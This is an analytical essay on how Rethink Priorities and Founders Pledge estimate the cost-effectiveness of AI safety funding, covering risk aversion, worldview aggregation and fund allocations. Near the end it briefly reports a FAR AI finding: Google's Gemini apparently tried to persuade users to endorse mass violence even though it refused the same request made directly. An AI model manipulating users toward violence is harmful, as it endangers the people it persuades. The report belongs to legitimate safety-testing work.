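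An average over a hundred rare futures would be fairly reliable, since about 89 would count in the project's favour and 11 against it, but collecting that many would take around 2.3 billion runs. The actual model has a more gradual spread of futures, so most batches will contain a few very large ones, but it also needs billions of runs.

Smaller projects are even harder to simulate. One commenter guessed that a typical project might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction. A batch would then contain one or two averted extinctions on average, and about 22% of batches would contain none. One user seems to have run into this problem when trying to make a small biological risk project look extremely cost-effective. The user assumed that humanity would last a hundred million years and spread at 90% of the speed of light, yet the result never rose much above 1,000 DALYs per $1,000. The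 developers explained that the user was probably seeing only the effect of averting lesser catastrophes. When they raised the probability of extinction, the model produced very large numbers.

A negative average from one batch is no evidence that a project does harm in expectation. The developers planned to let users run billions of samples, which would deal with the noise. The extra samples would not make the project more likely to succeed, though, and a donor sees only one outcome. When a user asked for larger future populations, one developer replied that higher numbers would raise the expected return without changing the risks, so the decision would still depend on the donor's attitude to risk.

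### The three kinds of risk aversion

Rethink Priorities distinguishes three attitudes that depart from expected value, and they pull in different directions for alignment work.

A donor with avoid-the-worst risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst states the world could be in, and so cares more about preventing a disaster than about securing an equally large gain. At first sight this favours alignment work, because human extinction is about as bad an outcome as most people can think of.

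Difference-making risk aversion is a donor's dislike of their own contribution achieving nothing or doing harm, as opposed to a concern about the state of the world as a whole. It counts heavily against a project that changes nothing in 99.6% of cases.

Ambiguity aversion is a reluctance to act on poorly known odds. A donor may bet on a coin toss but refuse a bet at supposedly equal odds on something nobody understands. The megaproject's 2.7% is a developer's guess, so ambiguity aversion counts against the project even if the guess is right.

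Duffy's opening example illustrates the difference-making version. A donor can choose either a 99% chance of saving ten people or a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The expected numbers saved are 9.9 and 12, so a donor who cares only about expected value would choose the 1% chance, but many people would not.

To represent risk-averse donors, Duffy and Clatterbuck adapted a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. The donor ranks the differences a donation could make from worst to best, starts with the value of the worst, and adds each improvement over the previous one. The donor first multiplies each improvement by a number smaller than the chance of doing at least that well, which is the weight an ordinary expected-value calculation would use.

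How much smaller depends on the donor. Duffy's "moderate" setting describes someone who would give up saving ten people for certain only if the chance of saving 1,000 was at least 5%, whereas a risk-neutral donor would accept 1%. One simple way to match this preference is to raise each probability to the power of 1.54, which turns 5% into 1%. The 99% chance of saving ten then counts as about 98.5%, so the safe option is worth 9.8 lives. The 1% chance of saving 1,200 counts as only 0.08%, so the gamble is worth about one. This donor values the safe option nearly ten times as much as the gamble, although the gamble has the higher expected value.

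The same arithmetic lowers the megaproject's score much more. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the project's value comes from averting or causing extinctions, and that each extinction matters equally. The project averts an extinction in 0.038% of runs and causes one in 0.0049%. The moderate weighting divides the chance of averting one by about 70 and multiplies the chance of causing one by about 1.5. The harm then outweighs the benefit, and the score drops from 154 to −32.

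| Chance of saving 1,000 that the donor needs before giving up ten for certain | Megaproject | Chicken campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (risk-neutral) | 154 | 719 |
| 2% | 17 | 693 |
| 3% | −15 | 673 |
| 5% (moderate) | −32 | 642 |

The chicken column is similarly simplified and treats a campaign as an 81% chance of a fixed benefit. The megaproject's score crosses zero at a threshold of about 2.4%. A donor doesn't have to be especially cautious to reject it, because the weighting shrinks very small chances of success much more than moderate ones. If the project could never backfire, its score would stay above zero but would be less than three DALYs per $1,000 at the moderate setting.

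### What risk aversion does to the ranking

The user's record shows the same pattern across the tool's several risk settings. The megaproject scores from −56 to 154, chicken campaigns from 221 to 717, and GiveWell's bar from 16 to 21. Even the lowest score for chicken campaigns is above the highest for the megaproject, so at the default moral weights, risk aversion widens an existing gap between them. Risk aversion matters much more for the choice between alignment and health, where it can turn the megaproject's sevenfold advantage into a loss.

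With the lower moral weights, a donor's attitude to risk would also affect the choice between alignment and chicken work. Dividing the chicken range by the same factor as before gives roughly 14 to 46, which falls within the megaproject's range. A risk-neutral donor would choose alignment, while a strongly risk-averse one would choose chicken work.

Duffy's report tests two types of existential risk project, neither specific to AI. The "risky" one has a lower chance of any effect and a higher chance of backfiring, but a larger effect if it works. The "conservative" one is the reverse. The table below comes from the November 2023 revision of *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* and assumes the benefit lasts 100 to 1,000 years. The scores are powers of ten, so 3 means 1,000 units of value per $1,000 and −3 means a loss of 1,000 units. The units can differ between columns,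 so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Risk-neutral | Difference-making, moderate | Ambiguity, higher | Avoid-the-worst, moderate | Avoid-the-worst plus higher ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential risk project | 3.2 | −3.3 | −3.1 | 2.3 | −2.2 |
| Conservative existential risk project | 2.8 | −1.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Hen campaigns | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
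| Bednets | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The risky project ranks slightly ahead of hens in the first column and far behind them in every other column. The conservative project does much better under ambiguity aversion, where it stays well ahead of bednets, but under difference-making risk aversion it ranks below doing nothing.

Its two very different scores come from a choice about what counts as making a difference. In the difference-making column, a project gets credit only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, while in the ambiguity column it gets credit for lowering the chance of one. An alignment team that makes extinction slightly less likely has clearly achieved something by the second standard but almost certainly nothing by the first. Duffy suspects the truth may lie in between, since a project can also help avert a catastrophe without being enough to avert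 it alone, but she leaves that case out because it is hard to model. It may be the usual case for alignment, as many laboratories and research groups work on overlapping parts of the problem.

In the avoid-the-worst column, the risky project falls from just above hens to well below them, which is surprising because donors who dread the worst outcomes might be expected to favour existential risk work. Part of the reason is that hens, if sentient, already suffer on a huge scale, so reducing their suffering also helps avoid the worst. Clatterbuck adds that a chance of backfire matters especially to these donors, since the project might bring about what they fear. She also doubts that extinction is the worst case, because a long future under a cruel AI dictatorship, or with far more factory farming than today, could be worse.

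Some forms of risk aversion can count against cage-free campaigns for hens. Duffy also tested a theory that gives large harms extra weight in proportion to their size. At the highest setting, the small chance that these campaigns do a lot of harm was enough to make them worse than doing nothing. Rethink Priorities still offers a version of that theory, weighted linear utility, in its tool for comparing funds.

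### Should risk aversion decide?

The main argument for allowing risk aversion is that maximizing expected value leads to conclusions few people can accept. A large enough prize makes up for any chance of success, however small. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a stranger who claims magical powers and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow for your wallet today. If you give the claim any chance of being true, the stranger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

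The megaproject is far less extreme, but it gets most of its score from one run in a thousand. If the user allows a long future, the score depends on guesses about space settlement that no one can check. Clatterbuck says working on these models made her more averse to ambiguity, because the results depended on whether she put some crucial probabilities at one in a million or one in a billion, and she had no idea which to choose.

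This seems a good reason to distrust the size of a very large estimate, but it is a weaker reason to prefer certainty for its own sake. Suppose a thousand donors can each either save one person for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 1,000. If they all choose the certain option, they save 1,000 people. If they all take the chance, they can expect to save about 10,000, although almost every donor will save no one. The people at risk have little reason to care which donor saves them.

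Alignment projects don't fit this picture perfectly, because they all bear on the same event. A thousand projects can't avert extinction ten times, and they may all fail together if alignment is impossible. But the point about whose contribution matters still applies. People with difference-making risk aversion care whether a particular donor's money changed the outcome, and every donor can be almost certain that theirs didn't, even when the effort was well worth making. Clatterbuck found this attitude plausible for a while but became less inclined towards it.

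It also makes inaction look better than it should. Almost any ambitious project might backfire, possibly in ways nobody has thought of. A donor who gives those possibilities extra weight, but doesn't count harms they didn't cause, will find fault with every option except doing nothing.

A commenter on Duffy's report questioned whether risk aversion makes sense here. In economics, people are averse to financial risk because an extra $1,000 is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, but the thousandth person saved matters as much as the first. The objection is right about where risk aversion usually comes from in economics, but Buchak's theory doesn't rely on extra benefits being worth less. Under that theory, the thousandth life still counts fully, and only the weight the donor gives to the chance of saving it changes. The disagreement is about whether a rational person may weigh chances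 this way.

Another reader cited the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument that even opponents of long shots may have to accept some of them. One option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. When the total is very uncertain for reasons unrelated to the donor, a long shot with a high expected value can pass this test against a safe bet. Tarsney thinks our uncertainty is probably large enough for existential risk work to pass, but says other reasonable estimates could reverse this conclusion. The reader doubted that the argument applies so neatly, because the same moral uncertainties affect the value of both the donor's project and everything else.

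Another disagreement is about whose attitude to risk should count. The people most affected by an extinction are those who would otherwise have lived later, and no one can ask them. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) discusses the claim that donors should assume people are risk-averse when they can't be asked. Some philosophers have argued that this assumption weakens the case for preventing extinction, because continued survival also carries serious risks. If they are right, caution on behalf of future people could count against even an alignment project that was certain to work.

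Even donors who accept some risk aversion have little guidance on how much to apply. Duffy chose her moderate level using intuition and a Twitter poll, in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted more than a 5% chance of saving 1,000 people. This is weak evidence for a setting that can change an estimate from 154 to a negative number. The poll does show that such risk aversion is common, which matters to a fund that spends other people's money.

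Donors don't have to give everything to the charity that ranks first under one theory. Buchak argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that avoiding risk and disliking ambiguity can each be a good reason to divide money between charities. Rethink Priorities says its leaders still calculate expected value when making their own decisions, but also check their options against other theories and look for work that does well under most of them. Chicken campaigns meet that standard at the default moral weights, but the megaproject doesn't. An alignment project with a much smaller chance of backfiring might come closer, particularly if it also did some good in futures where no catastrophe was coming, a benefit the 2023 model would not count.

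## Fund-level estimates in Rethink Priorities' 2026 model

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities began using a new model to decide where donors' money goes. The organization's Cross-Cause Fund, which gives to eight other funds, distributed more than $700,000 in its first round, as Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund*. Donor Compass, a short quiz with an advanced mode, runs the same model and lets donors replace its assumptions with their own.

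Two of the eight funds in the model work on global health (GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund) and three on animal welfare. The other three try to prevent catastrophes. Sentinel Bio works on biosecurity, and Longview Philanthropy runs one fund for nuclear weapons policy and another, the Frontier AI Fund, for AI safety. Rethink Priorities evaluates funds instead of single projects partly because funds already vet the work they support and partly because it lacks the capacity to assess many projects itself.

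Rethink Priorities expects the AI fund to support lobbying for AI regulation as well as alignment research, which makes the fund's score harder to interpret as an estimate for alignment. In its *Methodology*, Rethink Priorities also acknowledges that future grants may differ from the mix it assumed, and that the model leaves out how much the team trusts particular grantmakers.

### From grants to an allocation

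At its launch, the model worked in five steps:

1. The team estimates how much good an additional dollar does in each fund. It combines estimates for the kinds of work it expects the fund to support, and simulates the results thousands or millions of times. The units depend on the cause: years of life saved, disability averted and income doublings for health, years of suffering averted for animals, and expected years of life saved for catastrophes.
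2. The model arranges each fund's results in a grid of six time periods and eight risk profiles. The periods run from the first five years to everything after 500 years. A risk profile is a rule for turning a range of simulated results into one number. The simplest takes the average, another discounts the best outcomes, and another multiplies every loss by five.
3. The model scores each fund under 14 worldviews. A worldview is a set of moral weights, weights for the six periods, a risk profile and a discount for the effects of AI on other work.
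4. It allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step it lowers the scores of the funds that received money, because a fund's best opportunities get funded first.
5. It does this with nine different methods of combining the worldviews and averages the nine allocations, giving more weight to the methods the team trusts more.

Rethink Priorities bases its estimates of diminishing returns on internal assessments and input from outside experts and the fund managers. For each fund it draws a curve that starts at 1.0 and falls as money comes in. At 0.5, another dollar buys half as much as the first one did.

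The curves show that later grants do less good on average, but not why. A fund may run out of projects likely to work, or it may move on to projects more likely to backfire. The team acknowledges that the model treats these cases alike, although a donor averse to causing harm would see them very differently. An AI fund could plausibly face the second problem if it spent extra money on more ambitious attempts to influence policy.

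### One example in numbers

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* follows several imaginary donors through the calculation, using data from 31 March 2026. The first has $10 million, cares only about humans and is neutral about risk. This donor gives full weight to effects in the first five years and less to each later period, down to a tenth for anything after 500 years.

GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 years of life in the first period, 910 in the second, 325 in the third and 65 in the fourth. Weighting those periods at 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7 gives a total of about 12,900. The fund's effects on disability and income bring its score to 20,024. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* gives these impacts per $1 million, so the score is about 20 per $1,000, close to the 21 DALYs that the 2023 tool gave for GiveWell's funding bar.

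The catastrophe funds score about 26 orders of magnitude higher because the model counts the lives of all future generations as a benefit of averting extinction. The last column shows the scores for a donor who distrusts the most optimistic simulations.

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | "Upside skeptical" score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
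| AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The risk-neutral donor gives all $10 million to Sentinel Bio. With $100 million to give in steps of $10 million, the donor gives $60 million to Sentinel Bio and $40 million to the nuclear fund. These two funds' starting scores differ by less than 1%, so a slight fall in one fund's returns is enough to send the next $10 million to the other. The AI fund gets nothing because its starting score is a tenth of theirs, and it would receive money only after their returns had fallen by about 90%.

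The upside-sceptical donor gives everything to GiveWell. This profile gives full weight to simulated outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, the weight falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and to zero by the 99.9th.

Such a rule can turn a positive score negative, as it does for the 2023 megaproject. The project reduces the risk in 1.89% of runs, all in the discounted part of the range. If every success is equally large, the profile counts less than 3% of the benefit but all of the harm from the 0.81% of runs in which the project backfires, so the score drops from 154 to about −18.

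A project's score can be negative even if its most likely outcome isn't harmful. The megaproject will most likely have no effect, but its score turns negative because the rule removes most of the chance of success and none of the chance of harm. Rethink Priorities gives a different explanation for the negative scores in its example, which is that the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful.

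### What the AI fund's scores imply

Rethink Priorities lists its fund-level inputs separately. The walkthrough gives only the AI fund's total, not the risk reduction per dollar, the chance of no effect or the chance of harm. Readers can't work out the risk reduction from this total, which also depends on the assumed value of the future. When effects after 500 years are given a tenth of their full weight, the risk-neutral score corresponds to about 1.1 × 10³¹ years of life per $1 million. The fund could produce that many years with $1 million by removing one basis point of risk from a future worth 1.1 × 10³⁵ years, or a hundredth of a basis point from a future worth a hundred times more.

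Under the upside-sceptical profile, the outcomes that still count for the AI fund add up to a loss of about 26.5 × 10³⁰. The fund's risk-neutral score is a gain of 1.1 × 10³⁰, so the discounted best outcomes must contribute a gain of about 27.6 × 10³⁰, only slightly more than the loss from the rest.

A 4% cut in the contribution from those top outcomes would bring the AI fund's risk-neutral score to zero, while an increase of about 37% would make it equal to Sentinel Bio's. Sentinel Bio's top outcomes would have to contribute about 96% less for its score to reach zero.

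In the March data, harms cancel at least 96% of the AI fund's gains, compared with 13% in the 2023 megaproject. If good and bad effects are equally large on average, the 96% figure implies that an effect has at most a 51% chance of being good. If a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one, as in the megaproject, that chance is at most 24%, compared with 70% in the megaproject.

This is a remarkable assumption about work meant to make AI safer, and it deserves an explicit defence. It may also result partly from random noise in the simulation. If that noise can change either large total by a few per cent, the AI fund's risk-neutral score could be positive in one batch and negative in the next. The walkthrough gives no margin of error for this score.

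With these inputs, the profile for donors who especially dislike causing harm, which multiplies losses by five, would turn the AI fund's score into a loss of at least 10³², while Sentinel Bio's score might still be positive. The general arguments about backfire don't explain why AI grants would do so much more damage than biosecurity grants.

The team says it consulted experts in its network to make best guesses for poorly established inputs. One such input is how to divide the total risk of extinction among AI, biological threats and nuclear war, and the team warns that small changes in those shares can shift a significant part of the allocation. The team is also uncertain how much particular projects can reduce each risk. The models for all three catastrophe funds are largely based on the time-of-perils hypothesis, under which a temporary reduction in risk can protect a very long future.

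The animal estimates also rest on guesses, but they involve something that can be counted. In the discussion of Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, Duffy explained how she estimated the number of hens that cage-free campaigns help per dollar. Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews animal charities, had put The Humane League's figure at 11, with a range of 2 to 44. The Humane League's own report gave two hens per dollar between 2015 and 2024, without counting hens that would go cage-free sooner because of its work.

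Duffy assumed that including those hens would multiply the charity's figure by 6 to 15. She then cut the result by 70%, which she called a rough guess, because new money probably achieves less than past spending did. Weighting the two estimates equally gave an average of 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. A commenter questioned whether Animal Charity Evaluators' figure needed a similar cut, since it also described past spending. People can't debate the AI fund's estimate in the same way because there is no record of how much extinction risk past grants removed.

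### Combining 14 worldviews

The AI fund's prospects also depend on how the model combines conflicting worldviews. Rethink Priorities assigns each worldview a credence, or degree of belief, and the credences sum to 100%. Five worldviews with a combined credence of 30% ignore all effects more than 100 years away. Under those worldviews, averting extinction is worth no more than the human life it preserves over the next century.

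The simplest way to combine worldviews is to assign each a share of the budget equal to the donor's credence in it. If a donor has 80% credence in the upside-sceptical worldview in the example and 20% in the risk-neutral one, GiveWell gets $8 million of a $10 million budget and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million.

Another method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages each fund's scores across the worldviews, weighted by credence, and gives the money to the fund with the highest average. With the same credences, Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million. Its score under the risk-neutral worldview is so high that even a fifth of it outweighs everything else.

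The walkthrough doesn't calculate the AI fund's result under this method, but its scores allow the calculation. With credences of 80% and 20%, the fund averages about −2.1 × 10³¹, far below doing nothing. Because the method lets enormous scores dominate, the fund's average falls below zero once the upside-sceptical worldview has more than about 4% credence, whereas Sentinel Bio's stays positive up to about 96%.

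Rethink Priorities prefers bargaining methods, which treat worldviews like delegates who must negotiate a division of the money. These methods are meant to keep the whole budget from going to one worldview just because it assigns the largest numbers. The choice of method is a judgement, and the team says it affects the results.

Another hypothetical donor in the walkthrough has $100 million and divides credence among three groups of worldviews: 45% to a human-focused, risk-neutral group, 40% to an upside-sceptical group that values animals, and 15% to an upside-sceptical group that values only humans. If each group controls its share of the money, $40 million goes to animal welfare, $27 million to Sentinel Bio, $18 million to the nuclear fund and $15 million to GiveWell. The AI fund receives nothing in this or any other published scenario.

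### The Cross-Cause Fund's actual split

The Cross-Cause Fund uses different inputs from these examples. The allocation published at its launch, which Rethink Priorities had last revised on 18 May 2026, gave 46% to animal welfare, including 13% to the EA Animal Welfare Fund. That left 54% for global health and catastrophes together. The 46% and 13% figures come from commenters, and Rethink Priorities did not dispute them in its replies.

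Rethink Priorities posts each fund's current share on its *Cross-Cause Fund* homepage. It is less confident in how the catastrophe money is divided than in the rest of the split, because that division depends on how much existential risk comes from each source.

The assumed budget of $200 million also affects the split. The first distribution, about $700,000, was smaller than one $2 million step of the calculation. Had the model allocated only that sum, diminishing returns would hardly have mattered, and each worldview's share could have gone to the fund that ranked highest under it. With $200 million, the model also allocates money to funds that don't rank first under any worldview.

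Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* explains that each gift forms part of a "megadonor" whose combined giving could exhaust the best opportunities. This makes sense if the Cross-Cause Fund grows quickly or if other donors follow the same recommendations. Otherwise, the fund is spreading its money to avoid a crowding problem it is too small to create. The larger assumed budget probably helps the AI fund, at least under worldviews in which biosecurity scores higher than AI but AI still scores positively.

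### The 40% AI discount

The launch version of the model cut the scores of every fund outside AI safety by 40%. According to the announcement, this cut represented the chance that a near-term AI catastrophe would reduce the impact of other work. A Rethink Priorities researcher later wrote in the comments that it also covered less dramatic changes that might make a charity's work less effective or unnecessary.

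The researcher who chose the 40% said they had informally asked several people who work on cause prioritisation or AI, including some at AI laboratories, and then used their own judgement rather than a rigorous model. They hoped to improve the figure with formal surveys or a structured panel of experts.

The researcher reported that raising the discount to 90% gives the AI fund little more money and doesn't substantially change the share for animals, even though a larger discount should help the AI fund by making every alternative look worse. The March scores partly explain this.

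Under the risk-neutral worldview, the AI fund's main competitors are biosecurity and nuclear work. A 40% discount lowers Sentinel Bio's score to 6.7 × 10³⁰, about six times the AI fund's 1.10 × 10³⁰. A 90% discount lowers it to 1.12 × 10³⁰, still slightly above the AI fund's score but close enough that AI would get some of the money as returns from the other two funds diminish.

Under the upside-sceptical worldview, the discount does not change the AI fund's ranking. GiveWell's score falls from 19,796 to about 1,980, which is still above the AI fund's very large negative score, because a discount can shrink a positive score but cannot make it negative.

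The discount also doesn't change a preference for animals over health work, because it reduces both by the same proportion. If each worldview is allotted a fixed share of the budget, the share for a worldview that ranks an animal fund first will still go to animals unless the AI fund overtakes it. The researcher pointed to these interactions between risk attitudes, diminishing returns and aggregation. However much value the alternatives lose, a donor still needs a certain attitude to risk to fund work that is unlikely to succeed.

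The researcher also found that a 90% discount reduces the total for all catastrophe funds, and thought this was probably because it applies to biosecurity and nuclear work too. That can't be the whole explanation, because within a single worldview, cutting biosecurity and animal funds by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged, and the AI fund can only gain. The fall probably comes from how some methods combine worldviews, but the comments don't identify the cause.

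A single discount for all other work is a crude assumption. One commenter thought biosecurity experts could move to new tasks more easily than animal welfare workers as AI advanced. The researcher agreed this was possible and added that some AI catastrophes could involve biological weapons. Stockpiles of protective equipment would help in those cases, so AI progress might make some biosecurity work more valuable. The researcher thought future versions might use separate discounts for biosecurity and nuclear work, and that distinguishing a smaller effect from a lower chance of any effect could matter more than the exact percentage.

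### Is the animal share too large?

The commenter who questioned the 46% doubted that ordinary animal welfare projects deserved so much when AI might soon transform the world. Rethink Priorities replied that the 40% discount was probably large enough to cover this, and that animal funds could change what they support. It added that AI might even help them, for example by making farm conditions much cheaper to monitor. The commenter accepted that competent organisations would adapt somewhat, but suspected that many would find it hard.

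A flat 40% discount ignores when a campaign's benefits arrive. If a campaign improves hens' lives within five years, a transformation of farming in ten years cannot take those improvements away. A campaign that needs decades to produce benefits is much more vulnerable to such a change.

Rethink Priorities gives three main reasons for the large animal share: most of the individuals that can plausibly suffer are animals, some campaigns help very many of them at low cost, and the results are easier to observe than a reduction in catastrophic risk. It says the AI share is limited because much AI work is speculative, helping people who are suffering now is valuable, and even slight risk aversion reduces the share. These are reasons to consider more than the scale of a problem, but they don't show that the AI fund's estimated chances of success and harm are correct. Better estimates could change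 the fund's share even if moral views stayed the same.

A commenter also asked why the model included effects more than 500 years away but left out the effects of chicken campaigns on soil ants and termites, which could be very large. Duffy replied that researchers already had frameworks for modelling catastrophic risk and at least agreed that the end of civilisation would be bad, whereas nobody knew whether the effects on soil animals were good or bad overall.

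Her distinction is fair for the value of lowering risk but less convincing for the AI fund, because the model also includes uncertainty about whether AI grants lower the risk. In the March data, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel out. People can agree that extinction is bad without knowing whether a particular lobbying campaign or research programme makes it less likely.

### The backgrounds of the research team

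Nick Laing, another commenter, worried about the team's prior commitments. He asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to rank the researchers' interests from their published work. By his account, half of them had been strong advocates for animal welfare, and none seemed to have a special interest in global health. He praised the work but argued that a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices needed a team with more varied views.

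Marcus Davis, Rethink Priorities' chief executive, replied that Laing had listed the wrong people. Carmen van Schoubroeck, who led the project, began her career in this field as a global health researcher, and the organisation's health researchers had commented on the assumptions. Davis had chosen some of the inputs, including the aggregation methods. He had started a global health charity before working on animal welfare and AI projects.

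Laing answered that he had taken the names from the team page the fund's website had directed him to. His assumption was understandable, since Rethink Priorities says the project team comes mostly from its Worldview Investigations and Interdisciplinary Research teams, and he had looked up the first of these.

Davis and Laing agreed that no organisation in this field is free of bias, but disagreed about how to look for it. Davis compared Laing's method to counting the malaria specialists at GiveWell and concluding that they explain its enthusiasm for malaria charities. GiveWell might instead have hired them because malaria is important, he argued. He wanted critics to identify which inputs were wrong. Laing thought people's backgrounds were still worth discussing, because good researchers can reach opposite conclusions when their work depends on many assumptions.

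Davis's approach works best for assumptions that critics can easily judge for themselves. Anyone who thinks the weight on chickens is too high can enter a different one. The inputs for the AI fund are much harder to check, so it is more useful to know who supplied them and why.

Rethink Priorities has received grants from Longview, which manages the AI and nuclear funds, and from the organisations behind all three animal funds. It has also done commissioned research for GiveWell. It discloses these links and says it plays no part in the funds' grantmaking. The links extend to all three causes, so they don't clearly suggest a bias for or against AI.

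### Changes since the launch

Rethink Priorities has since replaced the flat AI discount with a separate multiplier for each fund. A multiplier below 1 means AI developments will make the fund less cost-effective, and one above 1 means they will make it more cost-effective. The model accounts separately for the chance that extinction cuts the benefits short. A donor can now assume that AI will undermine animal campaigns but increase the value of biosecurity, which the old discount did not allow.

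The model also uses six aggregation methods instead of nine, and it splits the old weights on future periods into two factors. One covers the possibility that an effect fades or that the future is smaller than expected. The other covers "cluelessness", the view that any guess about whether a distant effect is good or bad would be arbitrary. A donor who expects the benefits of AI grants to fade can now express that view without also claiming to be clueless about whether the grants' distant effects are good.

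The model also now separates the probability that an animal matters morally from the weight it should have if it does, which affects how alignment compares with animal work for risk-averse donors. Helping a chicken that has a 50% chance of feeling pain is riskier than helping one that certainly feels half as much as a human. Risk aversion can therefore count against animal campaigns, which may help beings that don't matter morally, as well as against AI grants, which may achieve nothing.

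Rethink Priorities is still preparing its promised sensitivity analysis, which the *Methodology* page describes as an analysis of how changes in the input distributions affect the recommendations. At the launch, Rethink Priorities told a commenter that it would release one soon, and in its answers to common questions it still tells readers to check back. For the AI fund, the most informative test would vary the chance and size of harm together with the best outcomes, since a change of a few per cent in either could reverse the sign of the fund's risk-neutral score in the March data.

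## Founders Pledge and the cost of a unit of risk reduction

Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommends charities in health, climate and catastrophic risk, but does not score them all in one unit. It calculates cost-effectiveness for work that helps people alive today, but its *How we think about charity evaluation* describes meaningful estimates for existential risk as "practically impossible". Other funders and researchers do estimate the cost of reducing risk, usually as a single figure.

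### How Founders Pledge judges catastrophic risk work

When Founders Pledge evaluates a health charity, it discounts its estimate for uncertainty. If a charity seems to save two lives per $1,000 but the researchers are 50% confident in that figure, they count one life. Where there are few usable numbers, they rely on "impact multipliers", features that make some charities in a field several times as effective as others. For example, an air pollution charity does more good where the pollution is worst. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, one of the organisation's guides for donors, calls such multipliers "quasi-quantitative heuristics" and favours measures that would still help if prevention failed.

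A multiplier measures a charity's effect only relative to another charity's. Suppose three independent features each double a charity's expected effect. A charity with all three has eight times the expected effect of an ordinary charity with none, but a donor can't work out what that effect is without knowing what the ordinary charity achieves. If the ordinary charity does harm on balance, which is possible in AI, multiplying its effect by eight gives eight times the harm. A donor can use the method to help choose between two AI charities, but not to show that either is better than bednets.

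Researchers at Founders Pledge also build a case for a grant, and colleagues and outside reviewers look for weaknesses in it. They examine each step between the grant and a lower risk, and recommend only grants with a "watertight" case. According to Founders Pledge's *Our approach to charity*, each recommended organisation usually takes about 20 days of research. Even after this scrutiny, a grant that depends on five steps, each 80% likely, has only a 33% chance of success.

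### Its AI recommendations and grants

In 2024 Founders Pledge published a guide to advanced AI for philanthropists, with a 140-page technical report. The announcement, *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, lists four priorities: making the world more resilient, improving governments' capacity, coordinating the major players and advancing technical safety research. It recommends one organisation for each, including FAR AI for technical research.

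FAR AI studies how to make AI systems resistant to errors, align them with human values and evaluate them reliably. Founders Pledge's *FAR AI* recommends the organization largely because of its record, which includes bringing Western and Chinese scientists together and influencing research at major AI laboratories. The recommendation contains no probability of success, effect size, duration or cost-effectiveness figure. Founders Pledge argues that private companies underinvest in safety because it is a public good, which is relevant to what would happen without the donor's money, but does not quantify this.

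The organisation also runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, donors gave the fund $8.3 million that year and it granted about $1.7 million to ten projects. The report calls one programme of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts "one of the most cost-effective approaches" to shaping international discussion of extreme risks from AI and biotechnology, but gives no cost-effectiveness estimate for it.

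Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* explains that the fund looks for gaps that the largest funders leave because their money is too slow or too politically constrained, and that it sometimes starts projects itself. If a project would not have existed otherwise, the donor can claim most of its effect. This is again a reason to expect a large counterfactual effect, but not an estimate of its size.

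In the first half of 2026, the fund and Founders Pledge's community of donors made five AI grants totaling about $1.16 million. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) gives the amount and purpose of each.

| Recipient | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $500,000 | Tests of AI manipulation for the EU AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 AI and biosecurity organisations |
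| Apart Research | $200,000 | More manipulation tests for the EU AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results |

Founders Pledge cites one measured result. FAR AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused the same request made directly. After FAR AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

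That is a large change in an AI system's behaviour, and it suggests that FAR AI is a capable grantee, but it is weak evidence of a reduction in extinction risk. The improvement came before the grant, Google might have found the problem itself, and nobody knows how much this kind of manipulation adds to the risk. The tested system also did what it was asked to do, which is closer to misuse than to misalignment. None of the five grants mainly funds alignment research, so they provide little evidence about how tractable alignment is.

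Founders Pledge's staff forecast things they can later check, such as how much money a charity will raise in the next year, but they refuse to estimate risk reduction. This may seem odd, because Founders Pledge argues that ignorance should make an estimate more uncertain and is no excuse for having none. It also points out that the difference between a 1% and a 0.001% chance of success changes a grant's expected value a thousandfold. The staff could forecast whether the EU AI Office will adopt FAR AI's tests, which they could also check later. Such a forecast would not reveal the effect on extinction risk, but over many grants it would show how often the staff are right about the earlier steps.

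NunoSempere (2026) expresses a similar preference in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which he wrote some years before posting it. He reviews ten ways to judge existential risk projects and recommends estimating intermediate outputs, such as research insights or policy engagement. He gives only a "maybe" to estimating the risk reduction directly, partly because the people who produce such figures may not trust them.

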